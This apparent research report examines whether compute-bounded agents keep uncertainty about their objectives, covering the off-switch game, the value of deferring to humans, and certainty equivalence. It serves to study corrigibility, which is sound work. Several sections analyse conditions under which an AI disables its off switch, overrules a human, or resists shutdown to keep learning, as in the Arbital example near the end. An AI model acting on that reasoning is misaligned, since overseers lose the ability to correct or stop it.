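# Whether compute-bounded agents keep track of uncertainty about their own objectives

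## Objective uncertainty, deference and limited computation

An agent has objective uncertainty when it holds a probability distribution over what it should be maximising. Some proposals for keeping AI systems under human control depend on this uncertainty. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to show them its plans and let them refuse, because their answer gives it information it lacks. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not work against them. In these proposals, corrigibility follows from the machine's pursuit of its payoff, without a separate rule requiring obedience.

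The standard models assume a machine that can hold a full probability distribution over possible objectives and revise it correctly, but real machines have finite memory and time. An agent is compute-bounded when its limited time, memory or processing power changes what it is best for it to do. Such an agent may do better, by its own standards, if it settles on one objective and acts on it. But limited computation might instead leave the agent less certain than an unlimited reasoner would be, and more willing to ask for guidance.

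### Rewards, beliefs and the assistance game

A reward function gives a number to each action an agent might take in each situation, and higher numbers are better. Most AI research gives the agent one reward function and treats it as correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the case where the machine doesn't know the reward function. In one example, a robot makes paperclips and staples for a person without knowing their relative value to that person. If θ is the weight on paperclips, a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 gives a different reward function, so a probability distribution over θ is a distribution over reward functions.

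The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If it considers all values of θ equally likely, 90 of either item is worth 45 on average and 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. A robot certain that θ is 0.8 would make 90 paperclips, worth 72.

The robot updates its distribution by Bayes' rule, which makes the new, or posterior, probability of each hypothesis proportional to its old probability times how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the person goes first, can make only two items, and makes two staples. A robot that expects her simply to make what she likes best then rules out every θ above one half. Its average estimate of θ falls to 0.25, and the best batch becomes 90 staples, worth 67.5 on average.

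In an assistance game, a human and a robot share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. Both know the prior distribution over possible payoffs. The robot has no preferences of its own, so it uses what it learns about the human's preferences to raise her payoff, which gives her a reason to teach it. For example, if she values a paperclip at θ = 0.48 and a staple at 1 − θ = 0.52, making one of each instead of two staples lowers her immediate payoff by 0.04. If the robot infers from this that it should make 50 of each instead of 90 staples, her payoff rises by 3.2.

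Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state of the world and its own belief about θ. This reduces how much a robot with limited memory has to store, but the robot can't, in general, discard the belief without playing worse.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as an assistance game with a single round. The machine has a possible action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the switch, for example), which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to either stop it, for 0, or let it go ahead, for U.

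If a machine is certain its action is worth 10, and a human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, the machine will act rather than wait, because waiting is worth only 9. It doesn't need a survival instinct to choose this, since being switched off would prevent it from gaining the 10. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine is indifferent between waiting and acting only if the human never errs.

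A machine that gives some probability to U being negative can learn from the human's choice, which carries information about whether U is positive or negative. The next section calculates how much that information is worth and how much human error it can withstand. Two of the rules already matter here. First, the human must choose based on what the action is worth to her. A machine that models the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, never does better by waiting. Second, her choice is the only source of information about U. The paper acknowledges that with other sources available, a machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

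Uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an unsure machine might not defer: it might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

### What limited computation means

An agent can be limited in time, memory, or the number of hypotheses it can consider. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, model people as having a restricted set of basic mental operations, each of which takes time, in a world that changes while they think. The same description fits a machine that has to act in real time.

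The number of possible objectives grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no questions about what a person wants can distinguish over a million possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Minecraft building game in which the assistant has to help build a house it can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so no computer could store a probability for each one.

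Planning with uncertainty about the objective takes more computation than storing that uncertainty. The standard way to solve an assistance game is to imagine a coordinator who, at every step, picks a complete rule for what the human should do under each possible objective. With three available actions and ten objectives there are 59,049 such rules, and with twenty objectives about 3.5 billion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, exact planning over beliefs is still too slow to do while the robot is running, except in special classes of game like the one they identify.

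The usual standard for an agent that can't carry out the ideal calculation is resource-rationality, which means making the best use of limited computation even where the result departs from ideal reasoning. Lieder and Griffiths define the best procedure as the one whose result has the highest expected value after subtracting the expected value of the resources it uses, including time the agent could have spent on something else. For example, a person who wants to win at least $5 and is offered seven gambles may take the second after seeing that all its payoffs exceed $5, without looking at the other five. Lieder and Griffiths also describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which the decision-maker attends to a few important variables and uses default values for the rest.

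That last shortcut is worrying here. If an agent ignores a variable that is a weight in the human's reward function, it treats the default value of that weight as part of the objective. The definition of resource-rationality applies to beliefs about goals as well as other beliefs, so whether an agent should keep them depends on how much they improve its decisions and how much computation they require (the value of computation, discussed in a later section).

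### How uncertainty goes missing

An agent may act without asking because it has already learned the goal. In the class of games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, one well-chosen human move is enough to identify the goal, provided the robot reads the move as a deliberate signal. The robot is then certain of the goal, and it should be, because the evidence has settled the question.

The agent may also have dropped the alternatives because keeping them took too much memory or computation. For example, the office-supplies robot might decide that 0.8 is the most likely value of θ and delete the others to free memory, even though the person has done nothing new. Here, collapse means replacing a distribution over objectives with one objective, or dropping some objectives from it, without evidence that warrants the change. The rest of this report is about whether limited computation causes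 collapse.

An agent may also never have been uncertain about its objective. Laidlaw and colleagues make this criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. They argue that rewarding single replies that raters like discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

The distinction between dropping uncertainty and never having it is not always clear. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utility from 30 noisy preferences and then chose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. A robot that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Robots using three different approximations of the full posterior did defer, and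 differed little from one another. The single estimate also took the least computation of the four methods. The robot that used it never represented uncertainty, but a developer who chose that method to save money would have dropped the uncertainty on the robot's behalf.

In principle, giving the machine more memory and time is a rough way to tell the cases apart. Some doubt should return if it had dropped plausible possibilities to save resources, but its confidence should stay the same if it had learned the answer. Extra capacity also won't restore doubt in a system whose design cannot represent uncertainty, so in that case one has to check whether the evidence ever justified the confidence.

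### Three questions to ask of any agent

The office-supplies robot's program contains an explicit distribution over θ that one can read, but a neural network need not store one. The Minecraft assistant's policy maps the history of the game to probabilities over actions, without keeping a list of possible houses and their probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues did train their network to predict rewards and the human's next actions, which is closer to a belief about the goal. Still, an outsider would struggle to tell from a large model's weights what the model is unsure of, and the lack of an explicit distribution doesn't show that it is certain.

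**Does the system act on its uncertainty?** This is often the only one of the three questions that anyone can test. The test is to vary how clear the goal is and check whether the system asks, hedges or waits more when the goal is less clear. A system can represent uncertainty without acting on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small example with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks and takes each human move at face value. At the critical point, the shape the person wants has one best next move, while the other shape has two equally good ones, including that same move. If the robot's prior probability for the wanted shape is b, its posterior after seeing a perfectly rational person make the right move is only 2b/(1 + b). A prior of one quarter therefore rises to just 0.4. The robot has not ruled out the wanted shape, but it still considers the other more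 likely and finishes that one, and no move by the person could have prevented this.

An assistant's inaction can also be mistaken for caution. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the basic version contributed essentially nothing to the house. They attribute this to early training, when the algorithm's clearest signal is that placing and breaking blocks tends to be wrong, so the policy learns to leave blocks alone. This inaction isn't deference, because deferring means proposing something and letting a person decide.

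An agent that has dropped a possible objective may be unable to recover it. If the office-supplies robot has deleted every θ but 0.8, evidence from any number of staples cannot restore the others by Bayes' rule, because zero times anything is zero. The robot would need a separate routine for reconsidering them. The better Minecraft assistant showed a mild case of recovery in its behaviour. It built walls too tall, and when the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra height. This doesn't settle whether the assistant had kept the lower wall as a possibility all along.

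### Two hypotheses about scarcity

The first hypothesis is that limited computation makes agents commit to one objective. Tracking several objectives takes computation at every decision but helps only when they call for different actions, so an agent short of computation would give up this tracking early. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) survey a formal version of this idea in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that can't gather enough information to identify its true environment, including its reward function, aims to learn a simplified substitute, and the less capacity it has, the cruder the substitute. But the paper's measure of crudeness is how far the substitute misjudges the value of actions, so a good simplification would tend to keep the distinctions that most affect those values, which may well be the ones an agent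 needs in order to defer.

The opposite hypothesis is that limited computation makes agents less certain of their objectives and more willing to ask. A well-calibrated agent that has processed only half the evidence should have a wider posterior than one that has processed all of it, and in the off-switch game a wider posterior strengthens the case for waiting for the human's decision. Asking can also save computation, because the human already knows the answer that the agent would otherwise have to work out.

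The same survey by Arumugam and colleagues also offers some support for this side. In a second family of models, which limits how much information can pass from the situation to the choice of action, very tight limits tend to produce more random behaviour. *Decision, Inference, and Information* likewise describes agents that trade reward against the amount of information they use as making partly random choices. This support is weaker than it first appears, because acting at random is different from doubting the goal and doesn't involve consulting anyone. The limit doesn't force randomness either, since an agent that always takes the same action also passes no information from situation to action.

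Benavoli and colleagues show that when sending messages carries a penalty, an unsure robot defers only when the expected benefit makes up for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot can also be too unsure to be useful, because one with no idea what the human wants can't pick a sensible action to propose.

Much of the disagreement concerns what an agent believes about its objective when its computation runs out. An agent that starts with a broad distribution over possible objectives and uses computation to narrow it will still be uncertain if interrupted, whereas one that starts with a single best guess and needs computation to consider alternatives will be left with that guess.

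## Calculating what deferring to a human is worth

The off-switch game lets us calculate how much an agent gains by waiting for a human, given what it believes about its objective. The calculation requires a description of how reliably the human decides and the agent's probability distribution over U, the value of its proposed action to the human.

### The incentive to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the human by a function π(U), the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead. A machine that waits for her expects E[π(U)U], where E is the average over the machine's belief about U. A machine that decides alone should act if the average of U is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, so it expects the larger of E[U] and 0. The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the difference:

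Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

A perfectly rational human approves every action worth zero or more and stops every action worth less. Suppose E[U] is positive, so that the machine would act if left alone. Waiting for this human changes the outcome only when the action is harmful, and then it saves the whole of the harm. If E[U] is negative, the machine would have switched itself off, and waiting gains the good actions it would have given up. Δ is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

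- Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the harm the machine expects to avoid
- Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the benefit it expects to keep

Neither can be negative, which gives Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. With a rational human, deferring is never worse than the best immediate act, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The theorem holds for any probability distribution over U and sets no minimum amount of doubt.

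Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice but doesn't know how much she would like it. Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because asking avoids a 40% chance of losing 20 on average.

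If Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper says when a machine that is certain of its objective will defer. If the machine is sure the action is worth some positive amount u, then Δ = −u(1 − π(u)), which is negative unless the human is sure to approve. If u is negative, then Δ = uπ(u), which is negative unless the human is sure to refuse. (The paper swaps these two cases, but its conclusion still holds.) A machine that is certain of its objective therefore defers only to a perfectly rational human.

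### How much human error deference can withstand

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not the hotel would suit her. In the first case, asking is then worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε, or 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10, the value of booking outright, until ε reaches about 31%. In the second case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which drops below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%, the threshold Neth gives.

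If Rob had kept only the mean of its belief, it would treat the hotel as worth exactly 10, and any error would make booking outright better than asking. Rob can choose between booking and not booking from the mean alone, but to decide whether to ask, it also needs to consider the possible payoffs below zero, because avoiding them is its only reason to ask.

Losing only some of the uncertainty also does damage. Suppose Rob saves memory by keeping only the payoffs between −10 and 30. The average is still 10, but the gain from asking falls from 8 to 1.25, and the error rate Rob can accept falls from 31% to 10%. If he keeps only the payoffs between 0 and 20, both fall to zero, even though Alice is as reliable as before and Rob has learned nothing new about her.

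The two kinds of human error don't matter equally. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of waiting from five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. (One term in their main theorem is misprinted, but it is correct in the proof.) Let a be the chance that Alice refuses a hotel she would like, and b the chance that she approves one she would dislike. With the belief from −10 to 90, asking is worth less than booking outright when 40.5a + 0.5b is more than 0.5. If a is zero, asking is never the worse choice, even if Alice approves everything. But if she refuses a little over 1.2% of the hotels she would like, Rob will book without asking, even if she never approves one she would dislike.

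If a machine is already inclined to act, a human who carelessly approves a bad action only removes the benefit of asking, because the machine would have acted anyway. Mistaken refusals block good actions, which gives the machine a reason to bypass the human. An overseer who presses the off switch whenever she is in doubt therefore weakens the machine's incentive to leave the switch alone.

Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, which Benavoli and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two answers available, a human who makes a mistake gives the same answer as one who chooses perversely. A more serious limit is that the five numbers are sufficient only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is. People presumably make more mistakes on close calls,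 where mistakes do less harm. If so, a fixed error rate overstates the harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a standard result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a later choice, for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule (Neth doubts that real machines can have this certainty). Yet in the second hotel case, with ε at 2%, Rob can meet all of Good's conditions and still not defer. Neth's explanation is that deferring commits Rob to doing what Alice says, as well as giving Rob information. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, Rob would book either way, so the expected value would be 40, the same as without hearing it. After a refusal, Rob would be about 84% sure that Alice actually dislikes the hotel, but booking would still be worth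 about 2.8 on average, because a hotel she dislikes is worth −5 to her on average and one she likes is worth 45.

Neth accepts that it is then reasonable for Rob to overrule her, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. The same difficulty arises with collapse. The machine uses its own belief to calculate what error rate it can accept, so if that belief has narrowed without evidence, the machine will conclude that it has good reason not to ask.

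### How fast the incentive shrinks

When the machine's belief about U is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the human is perfectly rational, the incentive is

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With the mean fixed at 1, the incentive falls much faster than the standard deviation. The last column gives the highest fixed rate of human error at which waiting still pays.

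| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to defer | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Halving the standard deviation from 2 to 1 divides the incentive by about five, and halving it again to 0.5 divides the incentive by about another twenty. At 0.25, the incentive is around two millionths, which is still positive, as Theorem 1 requires, but almost any other consideration could outweigh it.

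Limited computation can move a machine in either direction along this table, raising or lowering its incentive to wait. Suppose full processing of the evidence would reduce the standard deviation to 1. If the machine runs out of time while the standard deviation is still 2, its incentive to wait is nearly five times what it would be under the full posterior. If it saves memory by storing a belief with a standard deviation of 0.5, the incentive is about a twentieth of its value under the full posterior.

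Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper extends the calculation to a human who makes mistakes. For any Gaussian belief,

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

In the first term, σ² is the variance of the machine's belief. π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to approve when the action is worth slightly more. E[π′] averages that slope over the machine's belief and roughly measures how closely the human's decisions follow the action's worth.

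In the second term, |μ| is the absolute value of the mean, which is the expected loss from going against the machine's best guess. C is the event that the human corrects that guess, either by stopping an action the machine would have taken or by allowing one it would have given up. The product |μ|Pr(C) would therefore be the expected loss from waiting if the human's corrections were independent of U.

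The formula follows from a property of Gaussian variables. If U has mean μ and variance σ², then E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, the machine's alternative to deferring is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human stops the action. When μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, and the calculation works the same way.

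Suppose a human misjudges the value of each action by a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, and approves the action if it looks positive to her. The machine's best guess is again that the action is worth 1. If the standard deviation of the machine's estimate is 2, the two terms are about 0.65 and 0.33, so waiting gains 0.32. If it is 1, they are about 0.22 and 0.24, so the machine does slightly better by acting without her. The two cases differ only in how uncertain the machine is.

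Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar model of human error, in which the human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her answer approaches a coin toss. She is most likely to make a mistake when U is near zero. With β = 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time.

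Their example of a machine that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, the toddler's judgement is very poor, and it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. Most people would agree, but Δ depends on the car's confidence, justified or not, so a car that is wrongly sure of its objective has the same incentive to ignore its passenger.

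### Learning the belief from human choices

The off-switch theorems take the machine's belief as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also models how the machine forms that belief. In a signalling game, one player with private information sends a message, and the other acts on it. Here the human's message is a list of choices between pairs of options. In the running example, she compares risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter, with preferences such as 6.5 units over 3.5 and 7 over 5.

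The machine fits these choices with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for the utility of every option, including those the human has never compared. The machine then compares a new option with the one she already has, and it can adopt the new one, do nothing or let her decide. The human is boundedly rational, meaning that her limited abilities cause her to make errors, both in her original choices and in her answer to the machine.

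With a perfectly rational human, Benavoli and colleagues reach the same result as Theorem 1. With a boundedly rational one, a machine without uncertainty never defers, and a machine with uncertainty defers when its expected payoff from doing so is at least as high as from the best immediate act. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a fallible human. In their second model of bounded rationality, the human can't tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than a fixed amount. A machine without uncertainty then loses by deferring whenever the options are that close, and uncertainty is again necessary for the machine to always remain under supervision.

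The original game fixes the value of switching off at zero, so the machine is unsure only about the new option. In the signalling game it can also be unsure about the existing option, and only its uncertainty about the difference between the two matters. If Rob doesn't know how much Alice enjoys travelling, but her enjoyment would raise or lower the value of two hotels equally, this uncertainty gives Rob no reason to ask her which to book.

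The result also holds when the machine's certainty is mistaken. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the proposition depends only on whether the machine's posterior is a single point. Corollary 1 therefore applies to a machine that keeps only one best-fitting utility function, even if the human's choices left much about their utility uncertain. This explains why the robot with a single estimate never deferred in their simulations. They identify computing the posterior as the machine's computational bottleneck, so a compute-bounded agent has most reason to cut short the step that creates its incentive to defer.

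The paper concludes that designers shouldn't estimate human utility with a model that gives only point predictions, such as an ordinary neural network. The proposition supports this general warning but doesn't rule out all neural networks, since a network can be trained to output a distribution.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In all these models the human knows what the action is worth to her, even if she sometimes chooses wrongly. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a machine may act without asking even when the human is perfectly rational.

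In one example, a person wants to delete some files on a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The machine has a piece of code that works on only one version. Only the person knows which version the computer runs, and only the machine knows which version the code needs. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code written for 1.0 is worth 3 on that version and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running code written for 2.0 is worth 5 on that version and −5 on 1.0, which it crashes. Not running the code is worth 0.

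If the machine always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better, averaging 7/4, if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The machine is unsure whether legacy code will help or harm, so the condition in Theorem 1 holds, but the person can't tell which code she is approving.

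Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the machine has observed. Between that case and its opposite, giving the human more information or giving the machine less information can make the machine defer less often in optimal play.

### When asking has a price

Theorem 1 guarantees only that Δ, the incentive to defer, is above zero. That is enough reason to defer if asking doesn't reduce utility, but if asking reduces utility by c, the machine should defer only when Δ is greater than c. Rob should ask Alice in the first hotel case if asking reduces utility by less than 8, and in the second if it reduces utility by less than 0.5. The same comparison applies to the computation Rob needs to keep its distribution and work out whether to ask. If that computation reduced utility by 1 per decision, it would be worthwhile in the first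 case but not in the second.

Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending messages carries any penalty, a machine that is certain of its objective never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would be merely indifferent to deferring without the penalty. They advise people who want to keep control not to penalise the machine for sending messages.

Freedman and Gleave argue in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) that people may want an assistant that avoids some questions. A household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug would do very little harm, but it would take so much attention that it would be practically useless. A robot that accounts for the burden of its questions will therefore sometimes do best to take an action of uncertain value without asking. Such a robot still shuts down if someone explicitly tells it to, so they suggest treating corrigibility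 as a matter of degree.

Repeating the game also changes the robot's incentives. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to the first proposal by telling the robot to shut down, the robot can do better by staying on and using the other 99 rounds to find out whether she would like something else. Giving her a third answer, "wait", removes the problem in the model because she can then reject a proposal without ending the game. An order to shut down then means she has nothing better for the robot to do.

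*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates when a robot should ask a human for help. The robot is unsure why it has failed at a task, not what its objective is, but the calculation has the same form. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong one carries 10 more because the robot has to undo it and start again. Asking a question adds a penalty of 3. The human's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting without asking and 6 − 1.5p for asking first. The robot should ask when p is below about 0.59.

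That threshold depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 1, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82% sure of its diagnosis. If the penalty is 6, it should ask only when it is less than 24% sure, and if the penalty is 10, it should never ask.

An agent can often choose among several questions to ask, and sometimes it can look for the answer itself. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a rule for an agent that is unsure what its user wants. For each possible question, the agent calculates how much it expects the answer to improve its choice, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a net value above zero.

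*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a task with one missing requirement, which the agent can either search for or request from a person. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty for asking. In the paper's example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Each search also carries a penalty, which the agent weighs against the chance of success. An agent with little computation to spare may therefore do better to ask early, if the penalty for using the person's time is low enough.

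## Checking whether uncertainty can be dropped without loss

In some decisions, even an agent with unlimited memory and time could replace its distribution over objectives with the average objective and still choose the same actions. Before attributing an agent's loss of uncertainty to limited computation, one should therefore check whether that uncertainty would have affected its choices.

### The mean-reward equivalence

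The office-supplies robot considered every value of θ equally likely and made 50 of each item. A robot certain that θ is one half would make the same batch, because it would give every batch the same value that the unsure robot gets by averaging over θ.

The same holds for any agent that can learn nothing more about its reward. Let R(s) be the reward for being in situation s. Take any policy (a rule for choosing actions), and let w(s) be the number of times it is expected to lead to s, with later visits counting for less. The policy is then worth the sum of w(s)R(s) over all situations. An agent that is unsure of R averages this over its belief:

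E[Σ w(s)R(s)] = Σ w(s)E[R(s)]

The weights w(s) can be moved outside the average because they depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on R. The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward. Every policy therefore has the same expected value under the full distribution as under the mean alone, so the same policy is best in both cases.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a program that infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Behaviour rarely fits only one reward function, so the program produces a distribution over many. The paper proves that the best policy for the mean reward also minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true one. The program can therefore keep only the mean without loss, because it chooses a policy after it has finished observing the expert and has nothing left to learn.

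Only the mean has this property. Suppose the office-supplies robot thinks θ is 0.3 with probability 60% and 0.8 with probability 40%. The mean is 0.5, so the robot should make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it keeps only the most probable value, 0.3, it will make 90 staples and expect them to be worth 63, but under its original belief they are worth 45.

Using the mean also saves less computation than it might seem to, because the agent has to find the mean first. Ramachandran and Amir say it is hard to calculate directly even with the simplest prior, so they estimate it by sampling from the distribution. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends their theorem to continuous situations and actions, and trains a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. With enough data and a suitable network, the predictions converge on the posterior mean. In one experiment, a simulated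 robot arm learned to pick up and place objects from gestures that only reached towards the goal. It covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true reward. The network never represents a distribution, which does no harm if the arm has nothing more to learn. But when the training data missed regions that the arm might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the arm could exploit, and the mean alone doesn't indicate that a peak may be false.

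### Certainty equivalence

Economists found a similar result half a century earlier, for uncertainty about the world instead of the reward. In a linear-quadratic problem, actions have linear effects and losses grow with the square of the error. Suppose an agent chooses a number a and loses (a − W)², where W is unknown. Its expected loss is (a − E[W])² plus the variance of W. The variance adds the same loss whatever the agent chooses, so it should set a to the mean of W.

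Herbert Simon (1956) and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, extended this to plans with many steps. The best first action is the one the agent would take if every unknown quantity were at its mean. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks the result by raising the noise in a small control problem. The best decision rule stays the same, but expected losses rise.

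Certainty equivalence requires a quadratic loss, but the mean-reward result doesn't, because a policy's value is always linear in the reward. When the loss isn't quadratic, planning for the mean can give very poor results. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which the unknown quantity is nearly always −1 but has a small chance of being very large, so that its mean is zero. An agent that plans for zero has an expected loss almost three times the lowest possible.

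A linear-quadratic controller usually keeps learning while it acts. It can choose each action from its latest mean alone because its actions don't affect how much it learns. But it still has to track the uncertainty around that mean to calculate how far a new measurement should shift the mean.

Control theorists call an action's influence on later learning its dual effect. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse claimed in 1974 that, in linear problems with quadratic losses, certainty equivalence holds exactly when actions have no dual effect on the remaining variance. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in half of the proof and gave a counterexample in which certainty equivalence holds even though actions affect learning. This section needs only the other half, which is that a controller can act on the mean if its actions cannot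 change how much it learns.

### What an off switch changes

Asking a person for permission affects what an agent learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the mean-reward argument relies on the assumption that the agent can't learn more about its reward, and that an off switch violates this assumption because the agent gets evidence about its reward when someone presses the switch.

When Rob can ask Alice about the expensive hotel, the weights w(s) in the proof are no longer independent of R. The hotel is booked only if she approves, and she approves only if she would like it. In the first hotel case, asking is worth 18. Alice approves 60% of the time and the hotel is worth 10 on average, so multiplying the two gives only 6, which would make asking worse than booking outright. The difference of 12 is the covariance between her approval and the hotel's value, which Rob can't calculate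 from the mean.

This gives a test for any agent that holds a distribution over objectives. If no future observation could change its best action, the agent can replace the distribution with its mean and lose nothing.

The office-supplies robot should make 50 of each item when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, or about 0.44 and 0.56. If it knows that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, learning more about θ can't change what it should make. But the test has to cover later decisions too. Suppose the robot gets a faster machine that can make 95 of either item, or still 50 of each. Making only paperclips is then best when θ is above about 0.53, so it is worth asking about θ again, but a robot that had stored only the mean would have no reason to ask.

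The test measures what the agent loses according to its own beliefs, so an agent can pass it while ignoring people completely. Rob passes this way in the second hotel case when Alice errs 2% of the time, because booking remains his best choice even after she refuses.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* applies this reasoning to an agent that expects to run out of useful observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended the argument.

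In its example, an AI considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be true. It believes that people know which is right and would pursue something close to it if left alone. The AI starts optimising mostly for U₁, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. It can continue with U₁, switch to U₂ or U₃, optimise the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and let people pursue whatever they value.

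Arbital gives the condition for shutting down as an inequality. Suppose, for example, that the AI would score 100 by optimising the true function and 0 by optimising the wrong one, that no compromise scores more than 50 on average, and that people left to themselves would score 60. Shutting down is then the best of the five options, even though people are much worse optimisers than the AI. This holds only if the candidate functions conflict. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score higher than anything people would do, and the AI would refuse to shut down.

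The AI's sixth option is to avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is right, and then optimise that one. If it expects to identify the right function with probability q, this option is worth 100q minus any value lost by studying. If studying loses no value, this option beats shutting down when q is above 0.6. The prospect of learning is then enough reason for the AI to resist shutdown, even if it hasn't learned anything yet.

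Limited computation helps people here. An AI still does best to shut down if it can't expect to do better than 60%, or if it would lose more than 40 by studying.

Arbital explains why making the AI believe that it can't find out which utility function is right would not keep it deferring to people. The AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the true function, and in that case it can learn about the function by watching them. If no observation could ever show which function is right, the mean-reward equivalence applies, and the AI acts as if it had a single fixed utility function.

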